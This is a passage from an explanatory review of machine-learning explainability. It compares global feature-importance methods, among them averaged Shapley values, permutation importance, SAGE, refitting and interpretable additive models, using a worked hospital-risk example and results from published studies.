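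The square-root importance itself is harder to defend. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) used it to rank words for two text classifiers. They deleted words from each text in order of rank and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. Deleting the top-ranked words lowered it only slightly more than deleting random ones, and the first few deletions lowered it no more than random deletions did. This is probably because words such as "the" rank high by collecting a little weight in each of a great many texts. Dividing each word's total by the number of texts in which it had any weight produced better rankings for both classifiers.

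That correction has its own bias. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) point out in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that a word then gets a very high score if it occurs only once and happens to matter there. In the example model, the totals rank lactate first and the scanner last, but the averages over patients who have the feature (0.20, 0.10 and 0.50) rank the scanner first. The totals measure a feature's effect on estimates across the hospital, while the averages measure its effect on an estimate when it is present, so a committee looking for faults should ask for both.

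Explaining a whole dataset is also slow. Anchors is a method that looks for words that keep a classifier's decision the same while the rest of the text changes. The published program took almost two days to process 10,000 documents. Mor and colleagues wrote an improved version, then made the search for the most influential words up to 30 times faster than in that version, partly by dropping words that could no longer reach the top of the list.

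### Averaging Shapley values

The usual summary of Shapley values is the mean absolute value. For feature j and m patients it is

Iⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

where φᵢⱼ is the feature's Shapley value for patient i. Medical papers often print it as a bar chart. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, a study of children with sepsis, uses one to rank the variables in its model.

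For a yes-or-no feature in a model like the example, the mean absolute value is 2p(1 − p) times the size of the feature's weight, where p is the share of patients who have the feature. Using each hospital's own patients as the reference gives:

| Feature | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High lactate | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Fast breathing | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Portable scan | 0.038 | 0.240 |

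At hospital 1 the scanner ranks last, although it adds 0.48 to the estimates of 4% of patients, more than any other feature adds to any patient's estimate. It would rank above breathing if about 5% of patients had portable scans, and above lactate if about 11% did. The ranking depends on how common portable scans are as well as on the model, so one hospital's bar chart may not give the right ranking for another hospital's patients.

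According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), practitioners typically discard features with small averages. The paper treats a feature as safe to discard if it does not influence the model's output on the data. The scanner plainly does influence the output, so a committee would be badly wrong to conclude from the small average that the model hardly used it.

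To show more from the same numbers, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends plotting every patient as a dot, with one row per feature and the Shapley value on the horizontal axis. At hospital 1, the scanner's row would have 96% of its dots at −0.02 and the other 4% at +0.48, where they are hard to miss. In the paper's own model of mortality, many medical tests had long tails to the right, so a test that mattered little on average could greatly affect the predictions for a few people. The dots also show when a feature's effect depends on other features. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk by different amounts in different people, because the model assigned more risk to high blood pressure that began early in life. The sepsis study prints a plot of this kind next to its bar chart. If such a plot includes only the highest-ranked features, though, it can still leave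 out a feature that matters for only a few patients.

*Explainable AI for Trees* also used Shapley values to explain the error of a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, and plotted those values over time. When the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms, the overall error showed no noticeable effect, but the values for one of the rooms changed visibly. The same kind of plot revealed a temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed.

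### Direction, uncertainty and stability

Mean absolute values have no sign, so they cannot show whether a feature raises or lowers the estimates. Averaging the signed values does not show this either. In the example, every feature's signed Shapley values average exactly zero over the reference population, because the patients above the average cancel those below it.

Some features have no overall direction. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove that the feature with the highest mean absolute SHAP value can have a slope of zero in the best straight-line summary of the model. Their example is a model that adds a multiple of X₁² to a multiple of X₂, where X₁ is as often positive as negative. Body temperature could behave like this in a risk model, since fever and hypothermia are both dangerous.

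Their remedy, the φ-table, uses the k features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values to fit a linear regression to the model's outputs, with all variables rescaled to the same spread. It lists each feature's SHAP importance alongside its regression coefficient and a confidence interval. It also reports two measures for the table as a whole. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the regression reproduces, and stability is how little the coefficients change when the researchers resample the cases.

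On artificial data with known effects, 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction. Results on real data varied widely. For a model of a power plant's output, every selected feature had a clear direction and fidelity was 0.98. For a model of bicycle hire, 36% of the intervals included zero and fidelity was only 0.40. A model of Californian house prices had a fidelity of 0.78 but a stability of only 0.64, while the other six datasets all had a stability of about 0.89 or more, so a good fit does not guarantee reproducible coefficients. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the choice of features, so they are somewhat too narrow.

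A φ-table of the example model at hospital 1 would be useful only to a reader who checked its fidelity. With k = 2, the table omits the scanner and has a fidelity of 0.57, so something outside the table must account for the other 43% of the variation in the estimates. With k = 3, the coefficients are 0.67 for lactate, 0.34 for breathing and 0.66 for the scanner. The scanner's coefficient is almost as large as lactate's because regression uses squared differences, which give more weight to rare, large effects than absolute values do.

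Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared local and averaged SHAP values with the results of direct interventions on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, few of them active at once. They trained two classifiers to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and computed SHAP values for the classifiers. Then, for 100 sentences, they switched off features one at a time and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as GPT-2's next word.

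At first the sentence's own SHAP values seemed far better than the average over 2,000 sentences at identifying the features with large effects. But many features with high averages were inactive in any given sentence, so switching them off did nothing. The fairer comparison uses only active features. These are the rank correlations between the SHAP values and the measured effects:

| Classifier and question | Sentence's own values | Average over sentences |
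| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, size of effect | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear, direction of effect | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Small network, size of effect | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Small network, direction of effect | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The average captured the size of an effect at least as well as the local values did. However, the local values captured its direction better in about nine out of ten sentences, although their correlations were weak. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

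Part of that loss was built into the comparison, which averaged signed values. For the linear classifier, this average is a feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in the 2,000 explained sentences and its mean in 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the sign of the difference depends largely on chance. The result is a good argument against signed averages but weaker evidence about other ways of pooling, and it comes from one small language model and one task.

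### Grouping similar explanations

A single average over all patients can hide differences between groups of them. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) instead sort the explanations into groups. They convert each explanation to percentages, ignoring signs, to get a weighted ranking of the features. Two explanations are further apart when they rank a pair of features in opposite orders, especially if both give those features a lot of weight. A clustering algorithm then finds K groups and reports the most central explanation and the number of cases in each.

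In one test, Ibrahim and colleagues made artificial data in which only feature A was informative for 75% of cases and only feature B for the rest. The method found two groups, containing 72% and 28% of the cases. Feature A received 94% of the weight in the larger group, and feature B received 87% in the smaller one.

The example model suits this method well because, once the signs are removed, hospital 1's patients have only two different explanations. For 96% of them, lactate has 59% of the weight, breathing 29% and the scanner 12%. For the other 4%, the scanner has 76% of the weight. A committee that saw a small group of patients whose estimates depended mainly on the type of scanner would know what to ask next. Grouping explanations of images has exposed a watermark in much the same way. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025)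 uses groups for a related purpose, to map the different ways in which patients get similar predictions.

Groups are less distinct in real models. Someone has to choose K, the number of groups, and if it is too small, a group with 4% of the patients can merge into a larger one. Dropping the signs of the attributions also groups patients whose lactate raises their predicted risk with those whose lactate lowers it.

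### How many patients to explain

Every method described so far can find a fault only if it appears in the explanations someone has computed. Suppose the committee explains the model's predictions for 20 randomly chosen patients from hospital 1. The chance that at least one of these patients had a portable scan is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. To raise that chance to 95%, the committee must explain predictions for 74 patients.

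If the 20 explanations show no fault, the committee can work out how common a fault could still be. When a share p of all explanations would show it, the chance of seeing none in n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 clean explanations, the limit is 14%, so up to one patient in seven could still be affected. The limit falls to 4% with 74 clean explanations and to 1% with 299.

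These limits hold only if the patients are a random sample of the people the model will serve. At hospital 2, where 60% of patients have portable scans, explaining the predictions for four random patients would give a 97% chance of including one. Twenty clean explanations from hospital 1 put no limit on the rate at hospital 2. Neither do 20 cases that the supplier chose, or 20 patients from the same ward on the same night. Submodular pick is a good way to look for faults, but finding none among the cases it selects puts no limit on how common they might be.

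The inspector must also recognise the fault when she sees it. If she notices a suspicious scanner value only half the time, 20 explanations give her a 33% chance of catching it, and she needs 149 for a 95% chance. Her chances also depend on the type of explanation. The plain gradient shows the scanner's influence in any patient, while Shapley values barely show it except in patients with portable scans.

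### Checking explanations from outside

So far the committee has been able to trust the explanations. But a supplier who keeps the model secret could make up the explanations it sends with the estimates. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many cases an outsider would need to see to catch this. For example, an auditor might examine a company that screens job applicants. The auditor sees a random sample of applicants, the model's yes-or-no decision on each and the explanation of each decision, but cannot run the model.

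In their framework, an explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule meant to imitate the model inside that region. LIME, gradient methods and Anchors all roughly fit this description. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model for more than a chosen share γ of the people in its region. The auditor has to estimate how many explanations are bad. The crucial quantity is the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers.

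To check a rule, the auditor needs to see the model's decisions about other people in the same region. If the region covers one person in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one of them. One might hope to combine many weak checks of this kind across different regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this cannot work in general. For any auditor there is a model and a set of explanations for which a sample of

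n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases leaves the auditor with a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. Here ε is the error the auditor will tolerate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the number of cases needed therefore grows roughly as 1/λ. They also describe an auditor that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, by using one half of the sample to check the explanations of the other half, so the limit is close to the true requirement.

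The theorem assumes that at least one feature is continuous, such as weight or blood pressure, so it does not cover the example model. That model's three yes-or-no features allow only eight kinds of patient, and an auditor would soon see them all.

With many continuous features, the regions can become extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with a model that puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other. Each explanation is a linear rule that applies inside a ball. A large ball contains curved boundaries that no linear rule can follow, so for any point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its ball, or the ball covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population. That is one in 81 for d = 5, but about one in a billion for d = 20, and 20 is not many features for a clinical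 model. The example is artificial, and real patients may be easier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that Anchors can give explanations worth auditing for tables with few features, but they expect the problem to be severe for images, because a heatmap applies to hardly any image other than the one it explains.

The supplier could also shrink each region until it contained only the patient. The region's rule would then match the model perfectly but be useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes more generally that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still add nothing to the prediction.

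The theorem does not cover SHAP, because a Shapley value comes with neither a region nor a rule. This leaves the auditor with even less to check. She can confirm that the values add up to the estimate minus the average, but a dishonest supplier can easily invent values that do. For a patient with all three features, the true values are +0.10 for lactate, +0.05 for breathing and +0.48 for the scanner. The supplier could instead report +0.50, +0.11 and +0.02, which have the same sum.

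An auditor who can run the model can construct similar people instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample, as long as she knows enough medicine to keep them realistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see fuller access to the model's parameters or its training data as the only way forward, though they leave open what kind of access would be enough. They add that even a successful audit would not rule out explanations that mislead in some other way. A hospital should therefore secure the right to run the model before it signs the contract.

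### Reasons that hold for every patient

Sampling can show that a fault is rare, but some committees will want a guarantee that a feature never decides the outcome. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study such guarantees in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A set of features is a local sufficient reason if its values for one patient determine the model's decision whatever values the other features take, and a global sufficient reason if this holds for every possible patient.

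Suppose the example model raises an alarm whenever its estimate is 0.35 or more. A portable scan alone is enough to trigger the alarm, and so is high lactate combined with fast breathing. A patient with all three features therefore has two local sufficient reasons for the alarm, and nothing can be removed from either. If a supplier reports only the lactate and breathing, the explanation is true and a doctor would find it sensible, but she would not learn that the portable scan alone was also enough to trigger the alarm.

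The number of such local reasons can be enormous. If a model raises an alarm when at least 10 of 20 warning signs are present, any 10 signs are a sufficient reason for a patient who has all 20. That gives 184,756 reasons of the smallest possible size. By contrast, Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. A feature belongs to it if changing that feature alone would change the decision for at least one possible input. In the three-feature example, all three features belong to it.

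Testing one patient can therefore prove that the scanner matters. For the patient whose estimate is 0.30, switching to a portable scan alone sets off the alarm. To prove by testing patients that a feature never matters, we would have to test it with every combination of the other features, which is more than half a million combinations for a model with 20 yes-or-no features.

A clever program can sometimes avoid checking every combination. Bassan and colleagues worked out how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason for three kinds of model:

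| Model | For one patient | For every possible patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. No known method is fast for every NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. For a linear model, explaining one patient is easy because the program can read off how much each feature contributes to her score, but it cannot do this for all patients at once. For trees and networks, the global problem is easier. There is only one minimal global reason, so a program can find it by trying to remove the features one at a time, in any order. For a network, each attempt needs one run of a verification tool, which is software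 that tries to prove a property of the network for all inputs. Explaining single predictions therefore does not always take less computation than studying the whole model.

However, a global sufficient reason must hold for every possible input, including patients who could not exist. In a large network, almost any feature might change the decision for some unrealistic combination of the others. The minimal reason could then be the full list of features, which would not show how much each one affects decisions about real patients.

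## Measuring which features matter across the whole model

A committee can also directly measure how much each feature matters for real patients, without explaining any single prediction. It removes a feature's information and records how much worse the predictions become. Software can remove the information by shuffling the feature's values, averaging over its possible values, or training a new model without it. These methods measure different things, so a feature can be important by one method and worthless by another.

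### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced the oldest of these methods in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. Someone measures the model's error on held-out patients, shuffles one column of the data so that each patient gets another patient's value, and measures the error again. The permutation importance of feature j is the increase in error:

PFIⱼ = E[loss(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[loss(Y, f(X))]

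Here Y is the outcome, f is the model, X̃ⱼ is the shuffled feature and X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features, which keep their true values.

Suppose the committee uses squared error, with Y equal to 1 for patients who deteriorate and 0 for the rest. At hospital 1 the example model's mean squared error is 0.175, the lowest possible with these three features. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a feature raises the error on average by twice the feature's squared weight times its variance. The increase is 2 × 0.20² × 0.25 = 0.0200 for lactate, 2 × 0.50² × 0.0384 = 0.0192 for the scanner, and 0.0050 for breathing.

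The scanner had the smallest mean absolute Shapley value of the three features, but this measure squares the effects, so the scanner scores almost as high as lactate. It would score higher than lactate if 4.2% of patients had portable scans instead of 4%.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after shuffling by the error before it, instead of subtracting, and call the ratio model reliance. For lactate it is 0.195/0.175, or 1.11. The ratio is 1 if shuffling a feature doesn't change the error. It is below 1 if shuffling reduces the error, which can happen, for example, when the model treats a feature as raising the outcome but the feature actually lowers it.

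At hospital 2 the scanner's permutation importance is zero. The model's error is 0.325 both before and after the shuffle, because the model still adds 0.50 to the estimates of 60% of patients, and the average error doesn't depend on which patients they are. But the model does use the scanner, and setting the scanner's weight to zero would cut the error to 0.175.

To find out whether the model uses a feature, the committee should compare the model's estimates before and after the shuffle, not its errors. At hospital 2, the average squared change in the estimates is 0.12 for the scanner and 0.02 for lactate. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) that the two measurements agree under squared error if the model predicts perfectly. They also agree for the example model at hospital 1, where its estimates are right on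 average for every kind of patient.

### Shapley values of the loss

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, applies the Shapley formula to a model's accuracy instead of its output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a set of features A as the reduction in error from knowing them:

v(A) = E[loss(f∅, Y)] − E[loss(f_A(X_A), Y)]

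f∅ is the model's average prediction, which uses no information about the patient. f_A is the model's average output when the features in A have the patient's values and the rest vary. Averaging the gain from adding a feature over all orders gives its SAGE value, and the values add up to the whole model's improvement over its average prediction.

At hospital 1 the SAGE values are 0.0100 for lactate, 0.0096 for the scanner and 0.0025 for breathing, half the permutation figures. They are smaller because averaging over a feature's possible values harms the estimates less than giving the model a wrong value, as permutation does. The two methods differ much more at hospital 2, where the scanner's permutation importance is zero but its SAGE value is −0.0600, because revealing the type of scan makes the estimates worse than averaging over it. The three SAGE values there add up to −0.0475, so the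 model does worse than it would by giving every patient its own average estimate of 0.55.

Explaining each patient's error with Shapley values and averaging over patients would give the same SAGE values, but Covert and colleagues found that this took between 100 and 10,000 times as many runs of the model as estimating them directly. They also tested whether adding up the importance of a set of features predicts how well a model retrained on that set performs. SAGE did well, but permutation importance was almost as good. For example, the correlations were 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance on bank marketing data, and 0.861 and 0.858 on breast cancer subtype data. Permutation importance needs less computation and may be good enough for ranking features. The sign of a SAGE value is more useful for monitoring. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in the bank's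 test data, the month's SAGE value fell far below its earlier level.

### Refitting without a feature

The third approach trains a second model without the feature and compares its error with the first model's. Statisticians call it LOCO, for "leave out covariates":

LOCOⱼ = E[loss(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[loss(Y, f(X))]

f₋ⱼ is the new model, which has had the chance to adapt to the loss of feature j. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, replace both models with the best possible predictors, one with the feature and one without. Importance then becomes a property of the population and does not depend on any supplier's model. In practice, researchers estimate the best predictors with flexible learning programs.

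| Measurement | Lactate, either hospital | Breathing, either hospital | Scanner, hospital 1 | Scanner, hospital 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffling, squared change in estimates | 0.0200 | 0.0050 | 0.0192 | 0.1200 |
| Shuffling, rise in error | 0.0200 | 0.0050 | 0.0192 | 0 |
| SAGE | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0096 | −0.0600 |
| Refitting on that hospital's data | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0096 | 0 |

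The last column shows why a hospital should not rely on one measure. The first row shows that the model uses the scanner heavily at hospital 2, and the last row shows that the scanner carries no information about risk there, so the two rows together identify the fault.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, recommend dividing the refitting figure by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, the result is the feature's squared weight. At hospital 1, this gives 0.25 for the scanner, 0.04 for lactate and 0.01 for breathing. The scanner now comes first because the measure no longer depends on how rare portable scans are.

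Verdinelli and Wasserman also doubt that Shapley values of accuracy are worth the effort. The Shapley formula averages over every subset of the features, and most subsets make poor models that nobody would use. A Shapley value of 7.2 is also hard to interpret, whereas refitting the model without a feature shows how much the error increases. The objection is fair if the question is whether to keep collecting a measurement. But refitting does not help to find a harmful feature in a finished model, because the refitted model no longer contains the fault.

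### What a significant result means

Calling a feature *significant* can mean at least three things. In *xplainfi*, a paper describing software for measuring feature importance, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a fitted model, a learning program and the process that generated the data. A test on a fitted model compares its errors on each test patient with and without the feature's information, and a significant result means that this model's accuracy depends on the feature. A test on a learning program repeats the training on different samples and allows for the overlap between them. A test on the data-generating process checks whether any model could predict better with the feature than without it.

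None of these tests would detect that the example model uses the scanner at hospital 2, because the scanner does not contribute to accuracy there. The committee can detect this use by changing S and running the model again.

Suppose the committee tests the example model on 1,000 patients from hospital 1, with enough shuffles to average out their randomness. The 95% confidence intervals for permutation importance are about 0.020 ± 0.005 for lactate, 0.019 ± 0.006 for the scanner and 0.005 ± 0.003 for breathing. All three are significantly above zero, but the committee can't tell from these data whether lactate or the scanner matters more. A published ranking without intervals would hide this. Covert and colleagues calculate intervals for SAGE from the variation between samples, but Burk and colleagues leave such intervals out of their software because it is unclear how often they contain the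 true value.

Refitting tests have a further problem when a feature carries no information at all. The best predictor with the feature and the best predictor without it are then identical, so the chance variation in their measured accuracy cancels out. What remains is mostly error from fitting the models, which the usual standard error does not describe, and the test can give too many false alarms or almost none. Williamson and colleagues therefore measure the two accuracies on separate groups of patients, so that the variation no longer cancels and the standard error is right. They reject the claim of no importance if

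(v − v₋ⱼ − β) / SE > z

where v and v₋ⱼ are the accuracies with and without the feature, SE is the standard error of their difference, and z is 1.64 for a 5% test.

Setting β to zero tests whether a feature matters at all, but with enough patients even a trivial contribution becomes statistically significant. The hospital can instead set β to the smallest gain it cares about. If that is a 0.005 reduction in squared error, breathing, which contributes only 0.0025, should not pass the test however many patients the hospital includes.

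Testing many features also produces false positives. With 40 useless features and a 5% threshold, about two will seem significant by chance. Burk and colleagues suggest limiting the chance of even one false positive when confirming a claim. In exploratory work, it is often enough to limit the expected share of false positives among the features declared important.

### Correlated features

So far the features have been independent, but features of real patients rarely are. Suppose hospital 1 also records whether each patient is confined to bed, and that the bedridden patients are exactly the ones who get portable scans. The example model does not use the new feature.

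| Measurement at hospital 1 | Portable scan | Confined to bed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffling, rise in error | 0.0192 | 0 |
| Shuffling only among otherwise similar patients | 0 | 0 |
| Refitting without the feature | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE, hiding each feature independently | 0.0096 | 0 |
| SAGE, hiding it given the known features | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |

Refitting gives zero for both features because either can replace the other. A committee might conclude that neither matters and drop both, which would lower accuracy by 0.0096. When refitting, it should leave out related features together as well as one at a time. The last row gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses, because knowing that a patient is confined to bed reveals the type of scan.

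In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe the choice between the last two rows for explanations of single predictions. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Only the second kind of Shapley value gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use. Such credit could reveal that a model is reconstructing a forbidden feature, such as race, from permitted ones.

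Chen and colleagues argue that neither kind is right in general. For applicants refused a loan, they recommend explanations that are true to the model. When they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, the predicted risk of default fell much more if the ranking came from hiding features independently. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model each value computed that way is the amount that setting the feature to its average removes from the prediction. In a fairer second test, they took real gene measurements from leukemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a model that tends to keep only a few of any group of correlated genes. Sharing the credit among correlated features found more of the 40 genes.

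A hospital auditing a supplier's model should therefore hide features independently, but this creates patients who could not exist. In the example, shuffling the scanner leaves 7.7% of patients either with a portable scan but not confined to bed, or confined to bed but without a portable scan. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy in a model that also includes sex would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The example model behaves the same way for impossible patients as for real ones, but a flexible model has no data on such patients and can return almost anything.

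Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features with known effects, two of them strongly correlated, and measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values. In random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above three other features with the same true effect, and often above a feature with a larger one. Linear models gave the right order. Where a forest has no nearby data, it averages outcomes from distant cases, so shuffling even an irrelevant feature can change its predictions greatly.

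Borgonovo and colleagues found a more extreme case in a standard dataset of Boston house prices. For a regression with interactions between pairs of features, shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220, although the total variance of the prices was only 84. When they restricted the shuffle to realistic combinations, the increase fell to 0.72 and the feature no longer ranked first. SHAP was also affected, attributing +448 to the property tax rate for one house with a predicted price of 6.0. The random forest was hardly affected, so the problem depends on the model as well as the data.

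Their restricted shuffle first converts each feature to a bell-shaped scale. It then predicts the feature from the others, shuffles only the part it could not predict, and converts the result back. They prove that the new patients follow the real distribution if the dependence between features is a Gaussian copula. Another restricted method in the same paper reduced the figure of 220 only to 54, so a hospital should not treat either corrected figure as exact.

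Restricting the shuffle also changes what the importance score measures, which is now only the information that the other features lack. In the simulation with ten features, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the true importance of each correlated feature from 0.167 to 0.033, though its effect in the formula is the same. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with a disease, whether it adds anything to all the others, or whether a particular set of cheaper tests could replace it. Each of these questions needs a different importance score.

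They also show that ordinary shuffling can be a bad way to test whether a feature is associated with the outcome. Suppose X₁ has nothing to do with the outcome, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and a model predicts X₁ − X₂, which is always zero. Shuffling X₁ separates it from its copy and raises the squared error from 1 to 3. The resulting importance of 2 correctly describes the model, but it would be a mistake to conclude that X₁ is associated with the outcome.

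### Building local explanations from global ones

Global methods can also correct a weakness in explanations of single predictions. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that local Shapley values and LIME can assign importance to features that play no part in a particular prediction, even when all the features are independent and the calculations are exact.

A model might estimate the risk for a patient on an ordinary ward at 0.40 if lactate is high and zero otherwise, and for a patient in intensive care at 0.40 if blood pressure is low and zero otherwise. Suppose half the patients are on wards, half have high lactate and half have low blood pressure, all independently. The average estimate is then 0.20, and a ward patient with both abnormal readings gets 0.40. Shapley values attribute 0.15 of the difference to lactate and 0.05 to blood pressure, although no change in her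 blood pressure could affect her estimate while she is on the ward. Shapley values average over the orders in which features can be revealed, and the 0.05 comes from orders in which her blood pressure is revealed before her location, when the model might still be using the rule for intensive care.

Amoukou and Brunel count such credit as an error. It is an error if the doctor wants to know what to change for this patient, but the Shapley value is still a correct measure of how she compares with the average. If the features are independent, a feature that the model uses for nobody would still get zero credit.

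Their alternative, R-LOCO, works as follows.

1. Train one model with all the features and one without each feature in turn.
2. For every patient, record how much leaving out each feature worsens the prediction.
3. Group patients for whom the same features matter.
4. Average the figures within each group.
5. Assign a new patient to the group with the most similar patients, and use that group's averages as her explanation.

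In the ward example, successful grouping would separate the two locations and give blood pressure no importance for ward patients. Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on artificial models that switch rules in this way and counted how many of the truly relevant features each method ranked at the top, leaving out the features that do the switching.

| Method | Simple switching model | Model with interactions |
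| --- | --- | --- |
| Local Shapley values | 41% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 44% |
| Ordinary refitting, one ranking for everyone | 50% | 50% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true groups | 100% | 94% |

The gap between the last two rows shows how much the results depend on finding the right groups. Unless the method also records the direction of each change, it cannot separate two groups when a feature raises the outcome in one and lowers it equally in the other, because the squared errors are the same in both. The tests also favor R-LOCO, since the artificial models consist of the kind of regions it looks for. On real diabetes data, though, hiding the features that R-LOCO ranked highest damaged predictions more than hiding those chosen by the other methods.

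R-LOCO needs only a fixed set of inputs and predictions, so an outsider could apply it to a model its supplier keeps secret. But everyone in a group gets the same explanation, which leaves out what is peculiar to a single patient.

### Models that can be read whole

With some models, none of this measurement is needed to see how the model works. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia, using records of 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus contributions from some pairs of features:

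log-odds of death = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Log-odds rescale probability so that contributions can be added. Each fⱼ can be any curve, so the model can treat both very low and very high temperatures as dangerous. A doctor can see every curve on a graph, and each feature's contribution to a patient's score is the height of its curve at that patient's value. The same curves therefore describe the whole model and explain each prediction.

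One of the model's parts showed that a history of asthma lowered the risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. The hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of other pneumonia patients. The model was right about the risk for asthmatic patients who get that care, but it would have been dangerous to use it for its intended purpose of helping decide who could safely stay out of hospital.

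Researchers had found the same pattern in the 1990s, when a rule-learning program trained on these data produced a rule that asthma lowers risk. The team decided not to use the project's most accurate model, a neural network, on patients. They could have removed the effect of asthma, but they feared that the network had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed.

Accuracy on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. A global ranking would not have revealed it either. Asthma did help predict who died in these hospitals, so a test using any of the three methods could have found it significant. The additive model let Caruana and colleagues find the pattern and correct it, by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it. Deleting the asthma column before training would be less safe, because correlated features, such as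 asthma medicines, could take over part of its effect.

Cynthia Rudin, who worked with both Fisher and Borgonovo on the papers above, thinks that high-stakes decisions should normally rest on interpretable models like this one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an unreadable model cannot be entirely faithful, because a fully faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is wrong in one case in ten, users may not know which cases those are.

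She also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. She argues that when many models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is probably among them. The pneumonia study supports this, since the additive model scored 0.857 and a random forest scored 0.846 on the scale where guessing gives 0.5.

Several replies to Rudin have some force. Zachary Lipton had already argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a linear model with many features, or heavily processed ones, may be no easier to understand than a compact neural network. Alex John London observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have long used treatments such as lithium without knowing why they work, and would rather have careful proof of accuracy than an explanation of the mechanism. Rudin's case is also weaker for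 X-rays, because a single pixel has no medical meaning and any readable model must first turn pixels into features that do.

Her argument about faithfulness applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, not to narrower measurements, such as the effect of changing one feature for one patient. Such tests can find only the faults that someone thinks to test for, and nobody had a reason to test whether asthma was protective. A hospital has little reason to choose an opaque model if a readable one is as accurate.

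Someone reading a model still has to be able to recognize a mistake, and correlated features make this harder. If portable scans go to every patient confined to bed and to no one else, a model could put the whole weight of 0.50 on either feature or split it between them without changing its estimates at hospital 1.

### What a global ranking leaves unsaid

A feature can rank high even if changing it would not change what happens to patients. At hospital 1 the scanner is informative by every measure, but taking a patient to the radiology department for an ordinary X-ray would not make her safer. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions describe causes only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which are true even less often.

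**Direction.** Shuffling the asthma values gives a positive importance whether the model treats asthma as dangerous or protective. The φ-table described earlier adds a sign, but Kim and colleagues warn that its coefficients summarize how the model behaves, not how a feature affects patients.

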